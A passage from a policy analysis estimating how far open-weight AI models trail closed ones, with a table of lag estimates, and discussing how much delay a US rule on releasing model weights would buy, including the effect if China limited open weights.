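| 3 months (general ability, Raschka, December 2026) | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 4 months (general ability, Epoch AI, January to May 2026) | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 6–7 months (cyberattacks, Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months | 4–5 months | Up to 1 month |
| 8–10 months (private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 6–8 months | 2–4 months |

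The American models that companies publish are mostly towards the right of the table. When Amazon released Ergo's weights, the model was less capable overall than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so blocking the release would probably have caused no delay. The same is true of the Denver company's model, which only matches a Chinese one.

Meta's first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026 without its weights, is a better example of what a rule might catch. It scored about 155 on Epoch's index, while the best open model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four to six months, so a lead of three or four points is roughly two months. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the real lead may have been smaller.

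Two months could be enough to fix a particular browser flaw and get the update to most users. It is very little time for a hospital to replace old equipment, and it would do almost nothing to prepare a country for an engineered disease.

The assumption most likely to fail is that Chinese companies will keep publishing their weights. If Beijing imposed the limits on open weights that it was reportedly considering in July 2026, the Chinese models already online would remain available, but the strongest new open models might be American. A US rule could then keep abilities beyond those of existing open models from spreading until a developer in another country caught up.
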